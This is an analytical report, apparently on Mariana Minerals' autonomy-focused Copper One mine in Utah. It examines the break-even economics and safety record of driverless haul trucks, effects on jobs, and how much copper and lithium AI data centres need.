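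The 30% cut in refining costs has even less support. Saving electricity in the refinery would contribute very little, so most of the cut would have to come from recovering more copper, using less acid or employing fewer people.

### Why the savings may be smaller at a small mine

Most of the evidence comes from mines with dozens of large trucks. Caterpillar's *Cat® Minestar™ Command for Hauling Manages the Autonomous Ecosystem* (2024) announced a project at a Virginia quarry with different economics. Denise Johnson, a senior executive, said the company was automating four trucks that worked ten hours a day, instead of more than 100 working day and night. She said Caterpillar had to change its technology and processes so that the quarry could still make money.

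A control room and wireless network cost about the same whether they serve four trucks or ten, while wage savings grow with the fleet. The figures below are illustrative. Covering one truck for 16 hours a day, seven days a week, takes about 3.2 drivers, allowing for holidays and sickness. At $100,000 a year each, drivers cost $320,000 a year per truck. The table assumes the control room, network and support staff cost $1.5 million a year, and leaves out the price of the driverless kits.

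| Trucks | Drivers' wages saved each year | Shared costs each year | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1.3 million | $1.5 million | –$0.2 million |
| 10 | $3.2 million | $1.5 million | $1.7 million |
| 30 | $9.6 million | $1.5 million | $8.1 million |

On these assumptions, the mine needs to run five trucks for the driverless system to break even. Copper One probably needed three or four at its old output, so savings on wages alone might not have covered the system's cost there. A simpler system, such as Pronto's camera kit, could lower the break-even point. Driverless trucks could also be worth running at a loss if the mine couldn't find drivers.

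Removing drivers saves a small mine more per tonne than a large one, as long as the small mine moves enough rock to cover the shared costs of the control room and network. The largest Pilbara trucks carry about 360 tonnes, six times as much as a 60-tonne quarry truck, but each needs only one driver at a time. If the trips take equally long, the driver's wage per tonne is six times higher in the small truck. The shared costs are the weak point in Caldwell's argument that autonomy can break the dependence on scale, because they favour large mines even as wages become less important.

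Mariana could get around this by running several mines from one control room. It would need more mines first.

### Is Copper One the "world's only autonomy-first mine"?

Mariana calls Copper One the world's only "autonomy-first" mine and refinery. Deseret News shortened this to "the world's first autonomous mine", which is wrong if it means the first with driverless machines. By 2023, mining companies in the Pilbara already had driverless drills and trucks, and trains about 2.4 km long that ran to the ports, supervised remotely from Perth. Bagdad's driverless fleet was in full production six months before Copper One restarted.

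Mariana Minerals makes the narrower claim that the novelty is "not any single piece of autonomous equipment" but the software that coordinates the machines. Yet mines have connected their operations before. An ABB announcement (2015) described a single control system at Garpenberg that covered everything from the underground mine to the ore mill. The system brought the site's information and controls together, which is different from automatically choosing each truck's destination or each chemical dose. Garpenberg also sends its product elsewhere for smelting, whereas Copper One makes finished copper.

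Mariana uses its own software across mining, refining and construction, and The Salt Lake Tribune reports its claim to be the first to deploy autonomous tools in all three. This could well be true, partly because few other companies would group construction scheduling with truck dispatch. Being first would matter more if Mariana could show that connecting the three made copper cheaper, but it has not published a comparison of the costs.

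Caldwell said the "autonomy-first" Copper One would be the first mine "where delivering end-to-end autonomy is the priority", but outsiders can't check that against every other mine's priorities. It is easier to check his claim that full automation at other mines can take more than a decade, partly because they depend on outside technology companies. Bagdad finished converting its trucks about two and a half years after the announcement. That doesn't refute him, because Bagdad automated only haulage, but Mariana also gets its driverless trucks from an outside company.

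### Are driverless trucks safer?

Haulage is one of the most dangerous parts of mining, and a driverless truck removes one person from that danger. The *Final Rule* on surface equipment from the US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) lists vehicles that move material among the leading causes of serious and fatal accidents. In July 2026, a worker died in a haulage accident at Morenci, another of Freeport-McMoRan's Arizona copper mines, according to MSHA's *Preliminary Report of Accident* (2026).

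The strongest evidence that automation makes mines safer comes from Jimblebar, BHP's iron-ore mine in Western Australia. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024), a University of Queensland white paper, describes an analysis of haul-truck incidents there. The overall incident rate fell by more than 90% over the four years in which BHP introduced driverless trucks. The analysis used the mine's own records and covered only one site, where other safety measures may have improved at the same time. Still, such a large fall is hard to explain without the new trucks.

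Curtin University's *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (2022) compared driverless and manned trucks using 998 safety-related incidents from a single mine. Not every incident causes an injury, and with that many at one mine, most were presumably minor, so a 90% fall in incidents does not mean a 90% fall in deaths. Deaths are rare enough that one mine could run for years without showing a difference in deaths between driverless and manned trucks.

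Caterpillar announced in 2024 that its driverless trucks had moved more than 8.6 billion tonnes without any reported injuries, though this record comes from the manufacturer and covers only its own system. *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, from Western Australia's safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, describes a night-shift collision in which a driverless truck hit a manned water cart and slightly injured its driver. The regulator does not name the truck's manufacturer.

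A control-room operator had sent the truck through a turn that existed in the computer system but had no signs or markings on the ground. The water cart had a screen showing the truck's path, but its driver was not fully aware of where the truck would go. The truck detected the cart while travelling at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time. WorkSafe WA also blamed poor procedures for changing roads in the control system. Better sensors might have helped, and a sign at the turn would have too.

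Lost communications have caused other accidents:

- **Fortescue, Western Australia:** two driverless trucks collided, reportedly after the wi-fi link to the control centre failed, according to the news site MINING.COM's *Not so autonomous*. Fortescue said its driverless trucks had safely travelled over 24.7 million km since 2012.
- **Goonyella coal mine, Queensland:** an excavator operator left the cab after a communications failure. The connection came back while the operator was returning, and a driverless truck reversed into the excavator. Mining Monthly reports damage to the machine but no injuries.

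The water-cart and Goonyella accidents both happened where driverless trucks worked beside people. Freeport-McMoRan reduced that risk at Bagdad by keeping its driverless trucks in their own zone. People still drove a few vehicles at Copper One in August 2026, so the mine may face more of this risk now than it would with a fully manned or fully driverless fleet. Mariana has not published its traffic rules or accident figures.

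American regulators treat driverless trucks mostly as another kind of mobile equipment. MSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) confirms that its rule on such equipment applies to autonomous vehicles. The rule requires each mine to write a safety programme that identifies hazards and includes the views of miners and their representatives. Mariana therefore has to assess the risks of its own system, and the programme's effectiveness depends largely on how well it does so.

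Rules written for trucks with drivers do not always fit autonomous ones. The law firm Ogletree Deakins tells mine operators to contact MSHA's district managers if inspectors cite their autonomous vehicles under standards that do not apply. Western Australia's regulator requires competent control-room operators and stresses the need to check local conditions, according to AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*. A similar requirement would have addressed the unmarked turn in the water-cart accident.

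### Is there a shortage of workers?

Caldwell argues that automation fills jobs that mines cannot find people for. He writes that more than 200,000 American mine workers will retire this decade, while fewer than 400 mining engineering students graduate each year. In a Times-Independent story, he said that "we need to build around 500 new mines and refineries" in the next ten years, but that there aren't enough people to do it.

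The two labour figures concern different jobs. Most of the people retiring are not engineers, and a truck driver does not need an engineering degree. Driverless trucks would ease a shortage of drivers but increase the need for people who can maintain sensors, networks and software. The shortage of engineers is a better argument for MineOS and PlantOS, if they can take over decisions that experienced staff make now.

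Bagdad offers some support for the idea that mines struggle to recruit. It had 190 vacancies in the second quarter of 2026, about 15% of all its positions, even after moving more than 200 drivers into other work. Higher pay or better housing might fill some of them, so the vacancies do not prove that nobody is available, but they do suggest that automation was not leaving experienced mine workers without work.

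### What happened to the drivers at Bagdad

Freeport-McMoRan promised that no driver would lose a job with the company because of the conversion, and says it kept the promise. By mid-September 2025, all 217 drivers had found new roles. About 80 moved to shovels and other mine equipment, 15 retrained to work on the autonomous system, and the rest went to other departments.

In a CNBC interview quoted by InvestMETS, Caldwell said automation creates "a different class of jobs", in fields such as maintenance and networking. Only 7% of Bagdad's drivers moved into work on the autonomous system, while far more went on operating heavy machinery. Mariana plans to automate loaders too, and a mine that automated all of its equipment would have fewer jobs for its former drivers.

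The company can keep every driver and still end up with fewer jobs, because it will not need to hire new truck drivers when those 217 people eventually leave. Truck driving has been a way into well-paid mining work for people without a degree, so much of the loss may fall on people who would have applied in the future.

Research on workers' experience of automation is limited. *From truck driver to systems engineer* (2023), another Curtin University study, used interviews with 25 employees at one Western Australian mine to examine how their roles and workloads had changed, and noted that research in the industry had yet to explore frontline workers' experiences. The accounts from Bagdad and Copper One come mainly from company managers and local politicians, not from unions. Morenci, which has 3,931 employees, has no union, according to MSHA's accident report. Workers at a non-union mine depend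 on the company's promises about retraining and redundancy.

### Jobs in Utah

Mariana plans to expand its Utah workforce from about 80 people to around 300. Caldwell told FOX 13 News that the technology was "net increasing the number of jobs because the operation is operating". This is persuasive if the pit would otherwise have stayed closed. But with copper above $14,000, another company might have reopened it with human drivers, and the county might then have gained more jobs than Mariana will offer.

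The next table shows what the target implies for each worker. It compares Copper One with Copper World, a more conventional open-pit mine planned in Arizona. Mitsubishi, one of Mariana's investors, approved Copper World in October 2026 (Mishra, 2026, *Mitsubishi grants approval for Copper World mine in Arizona*). Mining is due to begin there in 2029 (Davis, 2026, *Copper World plans to start mining in 2029 with 500 permanent jobs*). Copper World's output figure is the average of about 85,000 tonnes a year from a 2023 study by Hudbay Minerals, Mitsubishi's partner.

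| | Copper per year (tonnes) | Workers | Tonnes per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper One, previous output and April 2026 staff | 2,500 | 80 | 31 |
| Copper One, 2030 target | 50,000 | 300 | 167 |
| Copper World, plan | 85,000 | 500 | 170 |

Mariana would produce more than five times as much copper per worker as before, but no more than Copper World expects to. That would still be an achievement for a smaller mine, since larger ones usually need fewer people per tonne, but it would not show that AI had made mining far less dependent on labour. The comparison is rough, because a mine that sells concentrate does not need refinery workers, and scrap could supply much of Mariana's total.

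If all 50,000 tonnes came from ore, the driverless trucks would matter much more. Copper One would need about 70 of the 60-tonne trucks if its rock matched the assumptions in the estimate for its old output. It would need about 150 if all the ore came from Lone Wolf, the site's largest deposit, where the ore is poorer and crews must clear more waste. Bagdad had about five drivers for each truck in its combined fleet. At that rate, Mariana would need roughly 350 to 750 drivers, more than its planned workforce. If most of the copper came from scrap, the mine would need far fewer trucks, and 300 people might be enough even without much automation.

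Where the jobs are matters to San Juan County, one of the poorest in Utah. In Western Australia, companies supervise driverless fleets from control rooms at the mines and from Perth, many hundreds of kilometres away. Copper One's control room is on site. But the shared control room that would make small mines cheaper to automate could be anywhere, and Mariana's headquarters are in San Francisco. County commissioner Lori Maughan told Deseret News that she hoped the mine would draw talent from other counties and states. She also wants it to bring tax revenue, which the county could collect even if some operators worked elsewhere.

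## How much would these mines matter to AI and to US metal supply?

San Juan County wants jobs and tax revenue from Copper One, but Mariana's backers mostly justify the company by AI's need for metals. Travis Kalanick, whose company Atoms owns one of Mariana's suppliers, told Garfinkle that the AI revolution depends on mining "a huge amount of minerals and metals". AI needs copper, but data centres account for only about 4% of world demand, and their builders can buy it from almost anywhere. Even if the Utah mine met its full production target, it would produce only about 3% of the refined copper that American manufacturers use.

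### How much copper a data centre needs

Copper carries electricity from a data centre's transformers to its servers and is also used in the cooling equipment. S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026) estimates that an AI training centre outside China needs 39 tonnes of copper per megawatt of capacity. The figure for China is 47 tonnes, because operators there often install twice as much power equipment as they need in case some of it fails. A cryptocurrency site without backup equipment needs 21 tonnes.

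Other estimates are lower. Tom's Hardware cites 27 tonnes per megawatt for a Microsoft data centre built in Chicago in 2009. S&P Global (2024) reported that analysts at the bank Macquarie put a modern data centre at only 4.2 tonnes per megawatt, partly because optical fibre is replacing copper data cables. The 2026 study also predicts that change but estimates it will save only 4 to 5 tonnes per megawatt.

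Higher voltages could save more copper. In *AI may not be the demand booster copper bulls expect*, Home describes a proposal by the chipmaker Nvidia to distribute power at 800 volts, which would let a wire of the same thickness carry 157% more power.

The per-megawatt figures leave out the power lines and power stations that serve a data centre. S&P's estimate of total data-centre demand, 1.1 million tonnes in 2025, includes a share of both. S&P counts about 20 gigawatts of new data centres that year, so the total works out to about 55 tonnes per megawatt.

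That 1.1 million tonnes was about 4% of world demand. Morgan Stanley forecast 740,000 tonnes for 2026, or 2.1% of demand, according to SMM's *AI Data Centers as a "Super Engine" for 2026 Copper Demand* (2026). Morgan Stanley's percentage implies world demand of about 35 million tonnes, more than S&P's 28 million, probably because it includes scrap that manufacturers melt down without refining.

### Data centres compared with other uses

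The table shows S&P Global's forecast. In the first two rows, the 2040 figures come from its *Substantial Shortfall in Copper Supply Widens as the Race for AI* (2026), and the 2025 figures are approximate.

| Use | 2025 (million tonnes) | 2040 (million tonnes) | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, appliances, machinery and other traditional uses | 18 | 23 | 36% |
| Power grids, renewable energy, batteries and electric vehicles | 8.5 | 15.7 | 51% |
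| Data centres and their power supply | 1.1 | 2.5 | 10% |
| Defence | 0.3 | 0.9 | 4% |
| Total | 28 | 42 | |

If data centres used no more copper in 2040 than in 2025, world demand would grow by 45% instead of 50%. Vehicles used about 4 million tonnes in 2025, nearly four times as much as data centres. In the United States, buildings account for 42% of copper use, according to Flanagan.

Google and several mining companies, including BHP, supported S&P's study. Miners benefit from forecasts of high demand, so the study's low estimate of AI's share of demand is fairly convincing.

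The forecast for data centres could still be too high, because it assumes that every new one can get electricity. Home reports that a data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build, while the average wait for a US grid connection was four years between 2018 and 2023. He also thinks gallium and germanium are more likely than copper to delay AI, since China restricted exports of both in 2023. Neither was among the metals Caldwell told Garfinkle he was pursuing.

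Copper is also a small part of a data centre's cost. At the end-of-November price of $12,175 a tonne, 39 tonnes per megawatt cost about $475,000. S&P puts an average new hyperscale data centre at $10 billion for 2 gigawatts, or $5 million per megawatt, which looks too low to include the chips. Even at that figure, doubling the copper price would raise the total cost by less than 10%.

Caldwell told Garfinkle that expensive copper would slow the modernisation of the economy. That claim is more plausible for the power grid, because copper makes up 10–15% of the price of transformers and power cables, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA).

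### What 50,000 tonnes would supply

Copper One's 2030 target equals about 11 days of American refined copper use. The next table compares it with Flanagan's figures for the whole country.

| | Tonnes | Copper One's target as a share |
|---|---|---|
| US consumption of refined copper, 2025 | 1,700,000 | 2.9% |
| US imports of refined copper, 2025 | 1,700,000 | 2.9% |
| US imports of refined copper, 2024 | 903,000 | 5.5% |
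| US refinery output, 2025 | 850,000 | 5.9% |

The 2024 import figure is the better guide, because traders rushed copper into the US in 2025 in case the government taxed it. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *Record US copper imports in 2025 far in excess of consumption* reports that imports rose 81% that year. Flanagan's estimate of US reliance on imports rose from 45% to 57%, which probably overstates the change for the same reason.

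The stockpiling continued in 2026. By the time the July trade figures came out, warehouses of the New York exchange COMEX held about 694,000 tonnes of copper, according to Mining Weekly's *US July copper imports hit highest level on record*. Copper One would take almost 14 years to produce that much at its target rate.

The amount of data-centre capacity the mine could supply depends on which estimate of copper use is right.

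| Estimate | Tonnes per megawatt | Megawatts a year from 50,000 tonnes | Megawatts a year from 2,500 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macquarie, 2024 | 4.2 | 11,900 | 595 |
| Microsoft's Chicago site | 27 | 1,850 | 93 |
| S&P, AI training outside China | 39 | 1,280 | 64 |
| S&P, all data centres with their power supply | 55 | 910 | 45 |

At 39 tonnes per megawatt, the target would supply enough metal for about 1.3 gigawatts a year, or 4% of the 30 gigawatts that S&P thinks the world could add annually through 2030. That would be a useful contribution from one small mine, but losing it would have little effect on AI companies.

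Mariana Minerals says, without giving a source, that American copper demand will nearly double by 2035. Wood Mackenzie expects world demand to grow by 24% over roughly the same period. American demand could grow faster, but the US used slightly less refined copper in 2025 than in 2021.

### Where lithium matters to AI

AI's demand for lithium comes mainly from batteries, since a data centre's processors, wiring and cooling equipment need almost none. Backup batteries keep the servers running for a few minutes until generators start. Much larger batteries, at the data centre or elsewhere on the grid, store electricity for hours.

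Storing hours of electricity for a data centre takes far more lithium than providing a few minutes of backup. Five minutes of backup for a 1-gigawatt data centre takes about 83 megawatt-hours of batteries, which require roughly 50 to 75 tonnes of lithium carbonate. Storing four hours of its electricity would take 2,400 to 3,600 tonnes, about a full year's output from Lithium One. Lithium One could therefore matter to AI if data centres rely heavily on solar power and batteries, but it would matter much less if they use gas turbines.

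The plant's output is hard to compare with American lithium demand because the US Geological Survey (USGS) withholds domestic production figures to protect company data. US imports contained 2,640 tonnes of lithium in 2021 (USGS, 2025). Lithium One's planned 3,000 tonnes of salts would contain up to 564 tonnes of lithium, or 21% of that amount. This share overstates the plant's importance because the import figure is old and excludes the lithium inside imported batteries.

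The Lithium One plant would supply only 0.2% of world lithium consumption, but it could raise American production by about a fifth or more. The United States produces less than 1% of the world's lithium, US energy secretary Chris Wright said in an announcement quoted by Mining Connection. World output in 2025 was about 290,000 tonnes.

### The refining bottleneck

The United States mines more copper than it refines. In 2025 it exported ore and concentrate containing 340,000 tonnes of copper, about a third of its mine output, while importing refined metal. Caldwell writes that it also exported roughly 950,000 tonnes of copper scrap in 2024, more than 40% of it to China. That total is slightly more than the country's refined copper imports that year, but scrap is not all copper, so refining it at home would not replace all of those imports.

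Building more smelters would be hard to justify financially. A smelter normally charges miners a fee to process their concentrate, but China has built so many smelters that the benchmark fee fell to zero in 2026, the IEA reports. Some smelters now pay miners for concentrate instead. Copper One avoids this problem because it does not need a smelter.

Leaching's own weakness is that it needs sulphuric acid. *Acid test*, an article on MINING.COM, reports that the effective closure of the Strait of Hormuz in February 2026 disrupted about half of the world's seaborne trade in sulphur, the main raw material for the acid. China then banned acid exports from May until the end of the year. Acid makes up about 13% of an average leaching operation's costs. Acid prices were falling again by late November. Mariana has not said how much it pays for acid or where it buys it.

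### How much of each metal China refines

The 90% figure reported for China's share of critical minerals processing does not apply to copper. Garfinkle writes that China "controls as much as 90% of critical minerals processing worldwide", and The Next Web gives the same figure shortly before calling copper "the chokepoint for electrification". The shares below are IEA figures from *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), a review by BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute.

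| Metal or mineral | China's share of refining | Mariana's plans |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | 47% | Produces it in Utah |
| Lithium | 74% | Building a plant in Texas |
| Nickel | 31% | Considering it |
| Cobalt | 76% | Considering it |
| Rare earths for magnets | 84% | Considering them |
| Battery-grade graphite | 94% | None announced |

The nickel figure understates China's influence, because Chinese-owned companies control about 75% of refining capacity in Indonesia, the largest producer. China produces only about 8% of the world's copper ore, although Garfinkle writes that it dominates global mining.

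Very little of America's imported copper comes directly from China. Chile supplied 68% of refined copper imports between 2021 and 2024, and Canada supplied 16%. New copper from Utah would therefore mostly replace metal from friendly countries. Mariana's lithium plant could do more to reduce dependence on China, provided American battery makers can use its product without sending it abroad for further processing.

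### Is a copper shortage coming?

The IEA projects that mines will supply about 25% less copper than the world needs in 2035. *Acid test* summarises the reasons. Average ore grades have fallen by 40% since 1991, and new mines take about 17 years to go from discovery to production. Only 5% of the copper deposits discovered in the past 35 years were found in the last decade. Expanding an existing mine has also become 65% more expensive per tonne of capacity since 2020, which is bad news for Mariana's plans in Utah.

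S&P expects a copper shortfall of 10 million tonnes by 2040, even if recycling more than doubles. Both forecasts compare expected demand with the supply from known projects. If copper becomes scarce, its price will rise until buyers use less or miners produce more, so the forecasts don't mean that factories will run out.

Some of that adjustment is already happening. A year earlier, the IEA projected a 30% gap for 2035, and the gap has narrowed because new projects advanced. The Democratic Republic of Congo and Zambia together added almost 650,000 tonnes a year to the supply outlook, 13 times Copper One's target. But Braden Harker of the US Geological Survey, quoted in Investing News Network's *Copper's Sharpest Monthly Decline Since 2011* (2026), said that "in the short run, supply barely responds to price".

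Buyers can switch to aluminium faster than miners can open new pits. Aluminium has only 60% of copper's conductivity, so its wires have to be thicker. Thicker wires are acceptable in overhead power lines and some transformers, but not in crowded server racks, where S&P expects copper to remain essential. Data centres would still benefit if other users switched, because that would leave more copper for them.

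Recent forecasts of copper shortages have a mixed record. Tom's Hardware reports that Wood Mackenzie predicted a deficit of 304,000 tonnes in 2025 and a larger one in 2026. But Smith (2026), in *US tariff threat upends copper surplus as prices test all-time peak*, reports that analysts saw no global shortage that August. Supplies tightened in China in November, partly because so much copper was in American warehouses.

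The forecasts for lithium look worse. In mid-October, Goldman Sachs still expected a deficit of 404,000 tonnes of lithium carbonate equivalent in 2026, according to *Lithiumpreis*, a German market report. By early December, the price had more than halved from its May peak, and Prime's *Стоимость лития в мире упала более чем вдвое, пишет Forbes* (2026), a Russian news report, attributed the fall to oversupply.

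Over the next decade, higher copper prices seem more likely than a physical shortage that stops AI companies from building. Higher prices would still help Mariana if they last long enough for it to expand the mine.

### Copper and lithium prices in late 2026

Both metals had become much cheaper by December. The copper peak comes from Reuters' *Copper set to test $15 000 as investors await US data* (2026). The last column assumes that Mariana reaches its full targets and sells all its lithium as lithium carbonate.

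| | 2026 peak per tonne | Latest price per tonne | Fall | Mariana's annual revenue at the latest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | $14,779 (8 September) | $12,175 (30 November) | 18% | $609 million |
| Lithium carbonate | $30,085 (13 May) | $13,263 (3 December) | 56% | $40 million |

If the copper cost $9,000 a tonne to produce, the annual surplus would be about $160 million, down from $250 million at a copper price of $14,000 a tonne. Lithium One would earn a third less than it would at the lithium price of $20,000 a tonne assumed earlier. Citi has cut its 2027 forecast for lithium carbonate from $20,000 to $12,000 a tonne.

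The copper price could fall further. finanzen.at's *Copper price sinks to 2026 low* (2026) describes analyst John Gross's study of the 11 previous copper booms. After each one, the price fell 32% to 69% from its peak. Leaching operations are already under pressure. finanzen.at's *Copper price erases Nvidia rebound as investors steer clear of metals* (2026) cites an estimate that about 10% of the copper they produce loses money at around $13,000 a tonne.

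AI now affects copper prices through investors as well as through construction. Many investors sold metals after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November, and copper jumped when Nvidia reinstated him. A loss of confidence in AI could therefore lower the price of Mariana's copper and make it harder for the company to raise money.

### How federal policy could help

The biggest undecided policy is a tariff on refined copper. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. Canyon News' *Copper Prices Rise 42% in a Year* reports that since August 2025 the government has used it to put a 50% tariff on semi-finished copper products such as pipe and wire, but not on refined copper. The government has considered a 15% tariff on refined copper in 2027, rising to 30% in 2028. The Commerce Department sent the president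 an update on the market in June 2026, but he had not announced a decision by the start of December.

If a 15% tariff raised American prices by the full amount, Mariana would earn about $1,800 more per tonne. That would add $91 million a year at 50,000 tonnes, but less than $5 million at the mine's old output. Prices could rise by less while the country still has a large stockpile. Scrap would probably become more expensive too, which would reduce the benefit. A tariff would also raise costs for the American data centres and power companies that Mariana says it wants to help.

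The US government added copper to its list of critical minerals in November 2025. Lithium has been on the list since 2018. Being listed strengthens the case for federal support but does not provide funding for mines.

Federal agencies have supported some of Mariana's competitors. In August 2026, the Energy Department awarded $500 million to seven mineral and battery companies, according to Reuters' *Trump administration to back US minerals projects with $500 million in grants* (2026). One of them, Lilac Solutions, will receive $100 million for its lithium plant in Utah, Industrial Info Resources reports. The government has also taken a stake in a large lithium project that already had a federal loan.

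Mariana was not among the seven companies, and it has not announced any federal grant or loan. It may have received some public money through In-Q-Tel, a Series B investor that gets most of its funding from the government.
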